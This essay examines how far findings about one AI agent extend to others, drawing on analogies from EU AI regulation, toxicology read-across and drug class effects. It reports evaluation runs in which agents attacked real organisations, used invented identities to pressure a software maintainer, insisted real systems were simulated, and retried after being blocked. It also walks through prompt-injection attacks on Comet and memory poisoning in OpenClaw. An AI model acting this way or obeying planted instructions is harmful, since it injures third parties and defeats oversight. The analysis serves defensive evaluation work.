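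None of the eight models repeated the attack on Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that reward cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents therefore doesn't generalise to every capable model, at least in this simplified form, and how a developer trains its model may be part of the reason.

Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates. Another AI system simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag runs, it had also stated, correctly, that some or all of the situation was fake.

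In another experiment, Anthropic kept the model the same and changed the information it was given. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from a point in the original incident where the model had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and recorded how often the model continued to engage with that company's systems.

| Information added | Continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
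| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A clear instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on permission. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that it was real and assumed it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 instead repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, continued despite growing evidence against this, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analyst who had studied only one of these incidents in depth could have recommended a safeguard that did little for the other model.

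A single run can be a poor guide even to the system that produced it. In July Anthropic noted that its internal research model had stopped its attack on its own once it recognised that the target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When Anthropic later reran the same model from the same point, the model backed away only about 5 per cent of the time.

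### Tests without an incident

To estimate how often models do this, an analyst needs the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic has published more than most developers about its searches, but even its figures don't give a useful rate. Its July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By September it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found seven, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell about 3,000-fold in six weeks because the second search included a vast number of transcripts from other kinds of work, in which Claude models had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

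A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an offensive task and an open connection to the internet. Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs in the misconfigured environment. Seven bad runs would be a rate of 10 per cent if there were 70 runs in total, but 0.1 per cent if there were 7,000. An analyst would need the same figure for Meta's and OpenAI's tests with Irregular, and for tests by any other developer that used the same environment and had no trouble.

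Organisations without an incident also have less to announce, so the public record probably overrepresents incidents. One exception is METR (2026), which stated at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This could mean that the agents behaved well or that few of them had the opportunity to misbehave.

The number of failures also depends on what is counted. Four of Anthropic's seven runs involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so one analyst could report seven failures and another, counting those four runs as one failure, could report four. Both would be correct, but a failure rate per run should use seven.

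### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the number of runs needed to calculate an incident rate. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a single evaluation in late July, in which AISI set seven models a difficult hacking exercise on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block attempts to use a model for hacking.

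In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

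AISI gives the number of runs for these two models and reports that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. The confidence intervals below use Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
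| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure of 8.2 per cent depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. With more runs of Mythos 5 it would probably have been higher, and with none it would have been about 1 per cent. It applies to this exercise, which was run with internet access and with the classifiers turned off, and not to AI agents in general.

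The intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. If the runs were independent, the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, but the true probability is higher by an unknown amount.

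In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. An impossible task may push a model towards forbidden methods, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Either condition could be absent from another test of the same models.

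Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of AISI's runs and severely harmful action in 82 per cent of Anthropic's simulated runs. The two tests define failure differently, and Anthropic's was designed to provoke it. Each figure depends mostly on the test conditions, so neither is a general failure rate for Mythos 5.

### Safeguards on and off

Commercial products usually come with their safeguards on. AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The results may still have some bearing on released products.

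Tests with the safeguards off show what the underlying model will do on its own. If that includes attacking strangers, a product built on the model depends on other protections to prevent this in similar situations. A buyer can reasonably ask what those protections are and whether anyone has tested them, but can't tell from AISI's results how often the product misbehaves.

For a released product, the rate of harm per task is roughly

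P(situation arises) × P(model attempts harm | situation) × P(nothing stops it | attempt).

AISI's runs provide evidence only about the second term. Using its figure of 21 per cent for Mythos 5, if a comparable situation arose in one task out of 10,000 and the safeguards missed 10 per cent of attempts, harm would occur in about two tasks per million. If the situation arose in one task out of 100 and the safeguards missed half the attempts, harm would occur in about one task per thousand, or 500 times as often. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, and AISI's data can't be used to determine which is closer to reality.

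Anthropic used the records of its first three incidents to check whether several safeguards would have intervened. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three almost immediately. Auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code that checks each proposed action before it runs, would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents.

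These results suggest that whether the behaviour is blocked depends on the safeguard and the model, which is a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's statement in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked it. An agent that runs the same Claude model in another scaffold may have no equivalent of auto mode. A monitor that Anthropic uses internally to review transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it followed the model's stated belief in treating everything as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

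The classifiers were triggered so early partly because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. The models' actions alone would also have triggered them, but those actions were hacking too. In the sandbox experiment, Mythos 5 was doing ordinary programming and data work, and it tried to cross a boundary in more than half of the runs. A filter that recognises cyberattacks might not detect an agent that oversteps its permissions while tidying a database, so Anthropic's result for the three incidents shouldn't be extended to ordinary work without another test.

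Checking old records also does not show how an agent responds when a safeguard blocks it. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would still have stopped Mythos 5 in most cases, but it did not test this enough to give a rate. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes both the models and the safeguards. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

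| Conclusion about a released product | What a test with safeguards off contributes |
|---|---|
| Its underlying model can take harmful action that nobody requested | Direct evidence, for the model version tested |
| Its safeguards matter in situations like the test | Good evidence |
| Its model is more prone to such action than another model | Some evidence, if both faced the same conditions in enough independent runs |
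| It causes harm in a certain share of sessions | Almost none, without the other two terms |
| Its safeguards are adequate | None, until someone tests the product with them on |

Some deployments are closer to the test without safeguards than to the public product. Developers use new models internally before release, and trusted partners may receive versions with fewer restrictions. AISI warns about capable agents in internal research and other privileged settings. If a security company runs Mythos 5 without classifiers and with an open internet connection, AISI's 43 runs are much more relevant than anything Anthropic reports about the public product. The company should still ask whether its tasks are as hard as AISI's, and whether its instructions specify which systems the agent must leave alone.

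## Rules for extending findings in AI regulation, toxicology and medicine

AI regulators, toxicologists and drug agencies often have to decide whether a finding about one product can replace a test of another. Unlike most people who analyse AI agents, they have either written rules for these decisions or long records of right and wrong ones.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed.

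A provider that follows the chapter must assess a new model's large-scale risks before release, normally with help from independent outside evaluators. It can skip some of this work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The talk *The EU Code of Practice* explains the purpose of this exemption with three Claude models. If Anthropic has shown that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it should have little more to do for those two.

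The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment that found the risk acceptable, and the Commission's AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models. It presumes it for another company's model only if the provider has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
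- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

- After identifying the risks, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible error. A low score counts in its favour because the benchmarks measure capabilities that could be misused. The provider may disregard a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
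- No known difference between the models could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

If information about the reference model is missing or the measurements are uncertain, the provider has to allow a wide enough safety margin.

A provider that relies on the rule must still identify risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It can omit the independent evaluations, free access for outside evaluators after release, and the public summary of the report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. The final text does not explicitly exempt the provider from conducting its own evaluations, although the talk makes the relief sound broader.

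The rule's weakest point is the first condition, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had a full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the provider also has a generous six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless the risk has become unacceptable.

Some companies' safety policies contain a looser comparison, the marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The AI Office accepts such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). This caution is reasonable because the competitor's release shows only that the danger already exists,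 not that anyone has judged it acceptable.

### What an outside analyst could meet

The rule applies to models, not to whole agents. Providers must consider the software that others are likely to build around a model, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that their evaluations must cover models integrated into larger systems. But two agents can share a model and still differ greatly, as OpenClaw and KimiClaw did. The Code also treats the same model with different tools as different versions. Each comparison covers only one version, so a model that qualifies without command-line access does not automatically qualify with it.

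An analyst outside the company could meet few of the conditions from public information.

| Condition | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|
| Reference model released before July 2025 or fully assessed | The release date, and the assessment if the provider publishes its result |
| Enough knowledge of the reference model | Very little for a closed model. An open model's parameters are public, but its training data and internal test results may not be |
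| No materially different risk scenario | Part of it, by studying how people use both models |
| Benchmark scores no higher | Often all of it, if both models are publicly available, although refusals can hide what a model is able to do |
| No known difference that raises the risk | Only that the outsider knows of none |

The last condition, like Steel's simple induction, is easiest to meet for someone who knows nothing about either model. The Code avoids this problem by also requiring knowledge of the reference model and a margin for missing information. An analyst who borrows the condition needs both requirements too.

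*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that even invited evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, which can lead them to miss or overestimate dangerous capabilities.

The Code requires much less evidence to take notice of a danger than to declare a model safe. A "similar model" is one that the provider assumes to be materially similar, and public information can be enough for that assumption. A serious incident or near miss with such a model can oblige the provider to update its own report. An outside analyst could therefore often meet the Code's standard for asking whether another company's incident matters, though seldom its standard for declaring a model safe.

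### Read-across in toxicology

Animal tests are slow and expensive, and companies sell far more chemicals than anyone can test fully. In read-across, toxicologists use data on one chemical, the source, to fill a gap in the data on a similar chemical, the target. OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals*, now in its third edition, explains how to form groups and justify such predictions. Not every chemical in a group needs every test, but the OECD expects the data on the group as a whole to be good enough to estimate the missing results.

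Toxicologists can look for a trend across several tested chemicals, such as whether toxicity rises with the length of a carbon chain. Reasoning from only one or a few tested chemicals, with no trend to rely on, is called the "analogue approach" (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2025). An analyst who reasons from a single agent also has no trend to rely on.

The European Chemicals Agency's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) sets out the criteria by which the agency's staff judge read-across. ECHA requires structural similarity but does not accept it as sufficient, because very similar substances can have very different effects. For example, ethylene glycol and propylene glycol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. The body turns ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze, into oxalic acid, which forms crystals that damage the kidneys. It turns propylene glycol mainly into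 lactic acid, which the body also produces normally, and food manufacturers use propylene glycol as an additive.

A company therefore has to explain why the shared part of the structure produces the effect and why the remaining differences don't matter. According to Teubner (2015), the crucial issue is which properties determine similarity for a particular effect. Two chemicals might be good analogues for skin irritation but poor ones for cancer. Teubner adds that it is hard to check a prediction without running the test it was meant to replace.

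The assessor grades each element of the argument on ECHA's five-point scale, starting with whether the company has identified the substances and their impurities. The top three grades are acceptable with high, medium or "just sufficient" confidence. The lower two distinguish arguments that better evidence might make acceptable from those that it could not. The Committee on Toxicity's *Summary of the EFSA Scientific Opinion* lists five steps, from defining the problem to assessing the uncertainty, and notes that each may add uncertainty. If each step were independently 90 per cent reliable, all five together would be 59 per cent reliable.

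In one case, regulators accepted a prediction about the preservative isobutylparaben. Its close relative butylparaben reduces sperm counts in rats, and the EU had already listed it as a hormone disruptor. In January 2023 ECHA added isobutylparaben to the same list, relying partly on the butylparaben data. The two molecules differ only in the shape of a short side chain. Darbre and colleagues had also shown in 2002 that isobutylparaben itself acts like oestrogen in human cells and in mice. The Nordic Council of Ministers later examined the case under ECHA's framework and graded the identification of the substances as acceptable with high confidence.

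The EU classifies several chemicals, including DEHP and DBP, as toxic to reproduction. Denmark tried to extend this finding to DINP, a related chemical that makes plastics flexible, by proposing the same classification. In March 2018 ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment decided that the evidence did not justify it. Researchers had already tested DINP on animals, so this was not a pure read-across, and the test results counted for more than DINP's resemblance to DEHP and DBP.

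### Drug class effects

Doctors speak of a class effect when drugs that work in the same way share a benefit or a harm. Statins, for example, all lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme in the liver. The other statins stayed in use when Bayer withdrew the statin cerivastatin in August 2001, after reports of deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure.

All statins can cause rhabdomyolysis, so that finding extended to the whole class, but the rate at which it occurred did not. In *Incidence of Hospitalized Rhabdomyolysis in Patients Treated With Lipid-Lowering Drugs*, Graham, Staffa and colleagues (2004) compared hospital cases among patients on different drugs, some of whom also took a fibrate, another kind of drug for blood fats.

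| Treatment | Cases per 10,000 patients treated for a year |
|---|---|
| Atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin | 0.44 |
| One of these three with a fibrate | 5.98 |
| Cerivastatin | 5.34 |
| Cerivastatin with a fibrate | 1,035 |

These rates are imprecise because they are based on small counts, but cerivastatin's rate was about 12 times that of the other three statins. About one in ten patients taking cerivastatin with a fibrate would have been hospitalised each year. The fibrate gemfibrozil slows the body's removal of cerivastatin, which raises its blood level several-fold. Gemfibrozil affects the other statins less, as the body removes them in partly different ways.

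Doctors also had direct evidence that other statins did more good than harm. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study of 1994, which followed 4,444 heart patients for about five years, 12 per cent of those on placebo died, compared with 8 per cent of those on simvastatin. Withdrawing every statin because of cerivastatin would probably have caused many deaths.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, had a wider effect on its class. It blocks COX-2, an enzyme that causes inflammation, but largely spares COX-1, a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because of a trial of 2,586 people, in which 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005).

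Researchers had already proposed a mechanism. COX-2 helps blood vessels make a substance that inhibits clotting, while platelets use COX-1 to make one that promotes it. Blocking only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely. If so, other COX-2 drugs should carry the same risk. In a trial of celecoxib that supported this prediction, Solomon, McMurray and colleagues (2005) found serious cardiovascular events in 1.0 per cent of patients on placebo, 2.3 per cent on 400 mg a day and 3.4 per cent on 800 mg. In April 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for the withdrawal of a third such drug, valdecoxib, partly because of severe skin reactions. It let celecoxib stay on the market with a prominent warning, and required similar warnings for older prescription painkillers of the same broad type.

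In a much larger trial published in 2016, Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues assigned 24,081 arthritis patients to celecoxib or one of two older painkillers, naproxen and ibuprofen. Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 2.3 per cent of patients on celecoxib, 2.5 per cent on naproxen and 2.7 per cent on ibuprofen. An analyst who had assumed in 2004 that celecoxib was as dangerous as rofecoxib would have overestimated its risk, at least for this use.

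But the trial did not clear celecoxib completely. Patients on celecoxib took about 209 mg a day on average, roughly half the lower dose in the earlier trial. No patients took a placebo, so the trial could not rule out that all three drugs raise the risk. More than two thirds stopped taking their assigned drug before the end. The result supports a claim about moderate doses compared with two other painkillers, and it does not contradict the earlier warning about high doses.

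### Different standards for warning and reassurance

Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a trial with 72 clotting events. Researchers needed more than 600 events, in a trial almost ten times as large, to conclude that celecoxib was no worse than two other drugs. The second conclusion required more evidence partly because a modest trial can show a clear excess of harm, while ruling out a small excess takes many more patients. The consequences of being wrong also affected how much evidence was needed.

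Suppose an analyst thinks that a target has a certain risk with probability p. A needless warning costs W, a false assurance of safety costs M, and a test that always gives the right answer costs T. Warning without a test has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and declaring the target safe without one has an expected cost of pM. Either makes sense only if it costs less than the test. The analyst should therefore

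- warn without testing if p > 1 − T/W
- declare the target safe without testing if p < T/M
- test in all other cases.

With invented costs of W = 4, M = 200 and T = 2, the analyst should warn if p is above 50 per cent and declare the target safe only if p is below 1 per cent. If no test is possible, warning is better than declaring the target safe whenever p exceeds W/(W + M), about 2 per cent.

This could produce so many warnings that users ignore them all, and a warning about one product may drive people to a worse one. The formula accounts for these risks through W. If the warning takes the form of a ban on a useful product and W rises to 150, the analyst needs to be almost 99 per cent sure before acting without a test. That fits the case of statins, where a note to doctors about muscle damage did little harm but a ban on the whole class would have done great harm.

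### Applying the rules to agents

The requirement for a mechanism is more explicit in toxicology than in the Code, although the Code's requirement that no new risk scenario be foreseeable serves a similar purpose. In all three fields, anyone extending a finding also needs to list the relevant differences and have some data on the target. For agents, the amount of evidence required should depend on whether the analyst wants to warn or reassure.

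| Requirement | To warn about a target | To reassure about a target |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | One plausible route to harm, taken from the case | Every foreseeable route, with a reason why each is closed |
| Differences | Any that would block that route | Any that might open a new one |
| Data on the target | Documentation showing that the main steps can occur | Tests of the target with the relevant model, tools and settings |

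If an attacker has planted instructions in OpenClaw's memory, an analyst can reasonably warn users of another personal agent whose documentation describes a memory that loads automatically and accepts text from web pages. If OpenClaw had resisted the attack, the same documentation would not be nearly enough to call the second agent safe, because that agent might store text that OpenClaw discards.

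The comparison with chemicals and drugs fails in several ways. One is that an agent can change every week, whereas celecoxib is the same molecule today as it was in 2004. The large celecoxib trial took about ten years from the first patient to publication, and an agent tested that slowly would have gone through many models by the end. Even the Code's six-month period for replacing a reference model is long for a system that can change weekly.

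Chemists can also analyse a sample to find out what it contains. Makers of hosted agents often don't disclose the model, the instructions or the filters, so an analyst may be unable to complete the first step of ECHA's assessment, which is to identify the source and the target. A person who learns how an agent's filter works can also write an attack to avoid it, whereas a poison doesn't adapt to the body's defences. A finding that a safeguard worked may therefore go out of date sooner than a finding that it failed.

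Toxicologists use read-across partly to spare animals, but testing an agent by attacking a dummy mailbox hurts nobody. The burden of a test, T, is therefore often small, so an analyst with access to an agent should rarely declare it safe on the grounds that a similar one passed.

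## How to write the scope of a conclusion

A sound finding can still mislead if the analyst words it too broadly. Many readers see only an abstract, a headline or a one-line summary. In published research, these often leave out the limits of the finding, but they need to include them.

### How often researchers overstate scope

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They searched a large research database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used a language model to sort the 112,303 results. The sorting model kept 18,574 papers and recorded whether each abstract's conclusion was about the model tested or about "AI" in general. After correcting for the sorting model's mistakes, they estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts (interval 47 to 58 per cent) drew a conclusion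 about "AI" in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23 per cent with each year of publication.

The models in these papers were often well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 set at 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the leading model at the time of the test. That is about 30 per cent more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

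That figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. When they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and when they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The audit is good evidence that papers lag behind the technology, but weaker evidence of how far they lag.

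Gringras and Salahshoor counted broad claims but did not repeat any of the tests, so their count does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Some of the claims may be true, since the newest model may fail at medical diagnosis just as an old one did.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when a general claim about "AI" is justified. It sorts systems into five types: hand-coded rules, learned models that people can read, learned models that they can't, general-purpose models, and agents. A researcher needs to distinguish two systems only if they affect a public value, such as accountability or equal treatment, differently. For example, the claim that AI decisions are hard to inspect may hold for every system that learns from data, so the general wording can be fair. The claim that a government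 needs large amounts of its own data to use AI holds for a model that an agency trains itself, but not for a general-purpose model that it buys.

Rystrøm and colleagues applied this test to 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025. In 55 per cent, they could not tell which type of system the researchers had studied. In 31 per cent, the researchers motivated their work with one type of system but studied another, and 41 per cent of the papers contained at least one conclusion broader than the evidence supported. Counting a paper as faulty for a single claim raised these rates, while allowing second coders to remove criticisms but not add them lowered the rates. None of the 91 papers studied an agent. Many of their findings about oversight assume that a person can check each output, but an agent may take several steps before anyone looks.

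Medical researchers have the same habit. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) reviewed 533 studies from four leading journals. The share that generalised beyond the countries studied was, by coincidence, also 52.5 per cent. Only about a tenth of these gave any reason, such as similar patients, to expect the result to hold elsewhere. Many of the results probably do hold elsewhere, since a vaccine that works in Denmark is likely to work in Sweden, but readers can't tell which ones the researchers had grounds to extend.

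About 84 per cent of articles in *The Lancet* contained a generalised claim, compared with 19 per cent in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. The association tells authors to limit conclusions to the population their sample represents. The review can't show that this instruction caused the difference, but *JAMA*'s articles show that a leading journal can use narrower wording.

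### The parts of a scope statement

A scope statement is the sentence or paragraph that specifies which systems a conclusion applies to, under what conditions, and as of what date. When a conclusion generalises from one agent to a class, its scope statement has seven parts.

1. The case and its date. The analyst names the release, the model and the settings, and gives the date of the test or of the description.
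2. The grade of the source. Readers need to know whether the evidence is a marketing page, the maker's documentation, a press report, the source code or an independent test.
3. The kind of claim. The analyst makes clear whether the conclusion is, for example, that a harm is possible or that it is common.
4. The features that define the class. These are the features without which the harm could not occur.
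5. The ground for extension. The analyst states whether the case and the other systems share a component or a causal mechanism, or merely resemble each other.
6. The known exclusions. "Does not apply to agents without memory" and "nobody has checked agents on other models" are different exclusions, and the analyst should keep them apart.
7. What would overturn the conclusion. The analyst describes a result that would lead to its withdrawal, and sets a date for reviewing it.

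Gringras and Salahshoor propose that every paper state the exact model version, the level of capability its claims concern and, where relevant, whether the model used extended reasoning. They estimate that this would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. A scope statement for a whole class of systems usually needs a paragraph.

When technical details are missing, Rystrøm and colleagues recommend using indirect evidence, such as the vendor's name, who trained the model, and what kinds of input and output the system handles. They also advise researchers to describe any remaining uncertainty rather than fall back on the term "AI". An analyst who can't identify the model in a hosted agent can still report that the agent reads email and sends replies.

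### A conclusion about agents with memory

Suppose an analyst has read OpenClaw's public documentation but tested nothing, and wants to warn people about agents that, like OpenClaw on its default settings, keep persistent memory, read untrusted content and act without approval. A first draft might read:

> OpenClaw shows that AI agents remember attackers' instructions and act on them later.

This sentence is too strong. Documentation can't show that an attack succeeds, and "AI agents" includes many with no memory. The sentence is also a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", so readers have to guess how many agents it covers.

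Readers who have to guess how widely a finding applies will often overestimate it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate medical and psychological findings in different wordings. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applied, generics scored about 0.4 points higher than the same findings in the past tense. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, so an expert may not notice how broad a sentence will sound to the public.

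A cautious colleague might then rewrite the draft as follows:

> AI agents with memory might pose security risks in some circumstances.

This is true, but it doesn't tell users which agents to worry about or what to change, and almost no evidence could refute it. In the same survey, one participant objected that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all" to say that a treatment might work. When asked how to report a finding, 64 per cent of people preferred "this study suggests", and only 6 per cent chose the generic. Participants were judging research findings rather than security warnings, but the complaint about "might" applies equally here.

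A version that fits the evidence is longer:

> According to OpenClaw's public documentation, read in October 2026, the agent by default can read web pages, loads a memory file at the start of each session and runs commands without asking for approval. If it works as documented, instructions hidden in a web page could enter its memory and make it take a harmful action in a later session. The same could happen in any agent that saves text from outside sources to memory, loads that memory in later sessions and can send, delete or buy things without effective approval, because the attack would follow the same steps. This warning does not apply to agents whose users check every new memory before it is saved, and we do not estimate how often attacks succeed. We would withdraw the warning if skilled testers repeatedly failed to plant instructions in several agents of this kind, and we will review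 it by April 2027.

The table explains the changes from the first draft.

| First draft | Final version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenClaw" | OpenClaw on its default settings, according to documentation read in October 2026 | Users change the settings, and developers change the software |
| "shows" | "If it works as documented" | The analyst has read a description and tested nothing |
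| "AI agents" | Agents that save outside text, load it later and act without effective approval | Without any one of these features, this harm can't occur |
| "remember" and "act" | "could enter its memory and make it take a harmful action" | The evidence supports a possibility, not a regular occurrence |
| "attackers' instructions" | "instructions hidden in a web page" | Testers and users need to know which route to check |
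| No ground for extension | "because the attack would pass through the same steps" | Readers can check each step in another agent |
| No limits | An exclusion, a result that would overturn the warning, and a review date | Readers can tell when the warning no longer applies |

The analyst also had to refine the three features in the original idea. "Persistent memory" was too broad because an agent may remember only what its user types into a settings page, which website text can't reach. "Without approval" became "without effective approval" because some users accept every request without reading it. Memory belongs in this definition, but not in the one for data theft, because the harm here is an action in a later session.

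The warning about other agents depends on those agents' features, so it would still hold if OpenClaw's documentation were wrong. If OpenClaw turned out to ask for approval by default, the analyst could no longer use it as an example but could still warn users of any agent that doesn't ask.

Better evidence justifies stronger wording only for the step it concerns. For the step from memory to action, the analyst can replace "could" with the success rates that Wang, Tu and colleagues measured in OpenClaw. The step from web page to memory still needs "could", because they assumed an attacker who could already reach the agent's stored files. Their rates apply only to OpenClaw on the four models they tested and should not appear in the sentence about other agents.

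Even a careful statement can lose its limits when someone summarises it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* gives the example of a study that found effects on "participants' climate change beliefs", which ChatGPT summarised as effects on "individuals' beliefs in climate change". In another example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" but still specified that the patients were adults with obesity. Two examples can't show which limits summaries usually keep, but an analyst would be unwise to rely on the past tense alone to limit a conclusion. A headline such as "Agents that save web text to memory and act without approval could obey an attacker days later" at least describes the class of agents in its grammatical subject.

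### Brave's warning about AI browsers

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser company Brave, published *Agentic Browser Security*, which described an attack on Perplexity Comet. The attack began with a Reddit comment that contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, Comet passed the comment to its model without separating it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib soon extended this finding to AI browsers in general.

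The agent then followed the instructions. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in the user's Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

This single demonstration is strong evidence that such an attack was possible in Comet at the time, but it isn't evidence of how often the attack would work. Chaikin and Sahib also warned that an attacker might gain access to bank accounts. They did not demonstrate this, and a bank may ask for a second confirmation that the agent can't supply.

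The August post already described the flaw as evidence of a "fundamental challenge with agentic AI browsers". In October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* went further, calling prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". They had found a second attack on Comet, which used faint text in a screenshot, and an attack on another browser, Fellou. They later added details of an attack on Opera Neon.

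They extended their conclusion to other browsers because of a shared mechanism. They argued that in each browser, text from a web page reached the model without being clearly separated from the user's request, and the agent could take powerful actions. The Fellou test supports this, and it also shows why the mechanism is a better basis for a warning than the original attack. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open, so a warning about hidden text alone would have missed its main weakness.

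Even three browsers were too few to support a claim about "the entire category". Brave chose which products to examine, and its posts don't report how many attacks failed or how many browsers resisted them. In August its researchers also looked at a tool called Nanobrowser but reported no result for it. Brave was developing a similar feature for its own assistant, Leo, so it had a commercial interest in the subject as well as the expertise to test it. Chaikin and Sahib also based their wider claim on what security researchers already knew about prompt injection. Willison (2025) wrote of the August post that Brave had "unsurprisingly" found serious holes.

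Later tests supported part of the claim. Brave's own retests showed how quickly a statement about one product can go out of date. Perplexity first tried to fix the flaw two days after Brave reported it, and Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone, but after publishing, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

Every model failed at least once in Gray Swan's competition later that year, which suggests that the problem was widespread, though the competition did not test the browsers themselves. Claude Opus 5's perfect score in Anthropic's browser tests is evidence to the contrary, and a good reason to include the date when repeating a 2025 claim about every AI browser.

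Brave's wording became stronger over time. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later summary on Sahib's own website, states that the further disclosures "proved" that the "entire industry is at severe security risk". The evidence supports a narrower statement:

> By October 2025, Brave had made the agents in Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon follow instructions planted in web content. Any browser that gives its model web text without reliably separating that text from the user's request, and lets the agent act in logged-in accounts, should be treated as exposed until someone has tested it. Brave did not measure how often attacks succeed.

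### Warning before the evidence is complete

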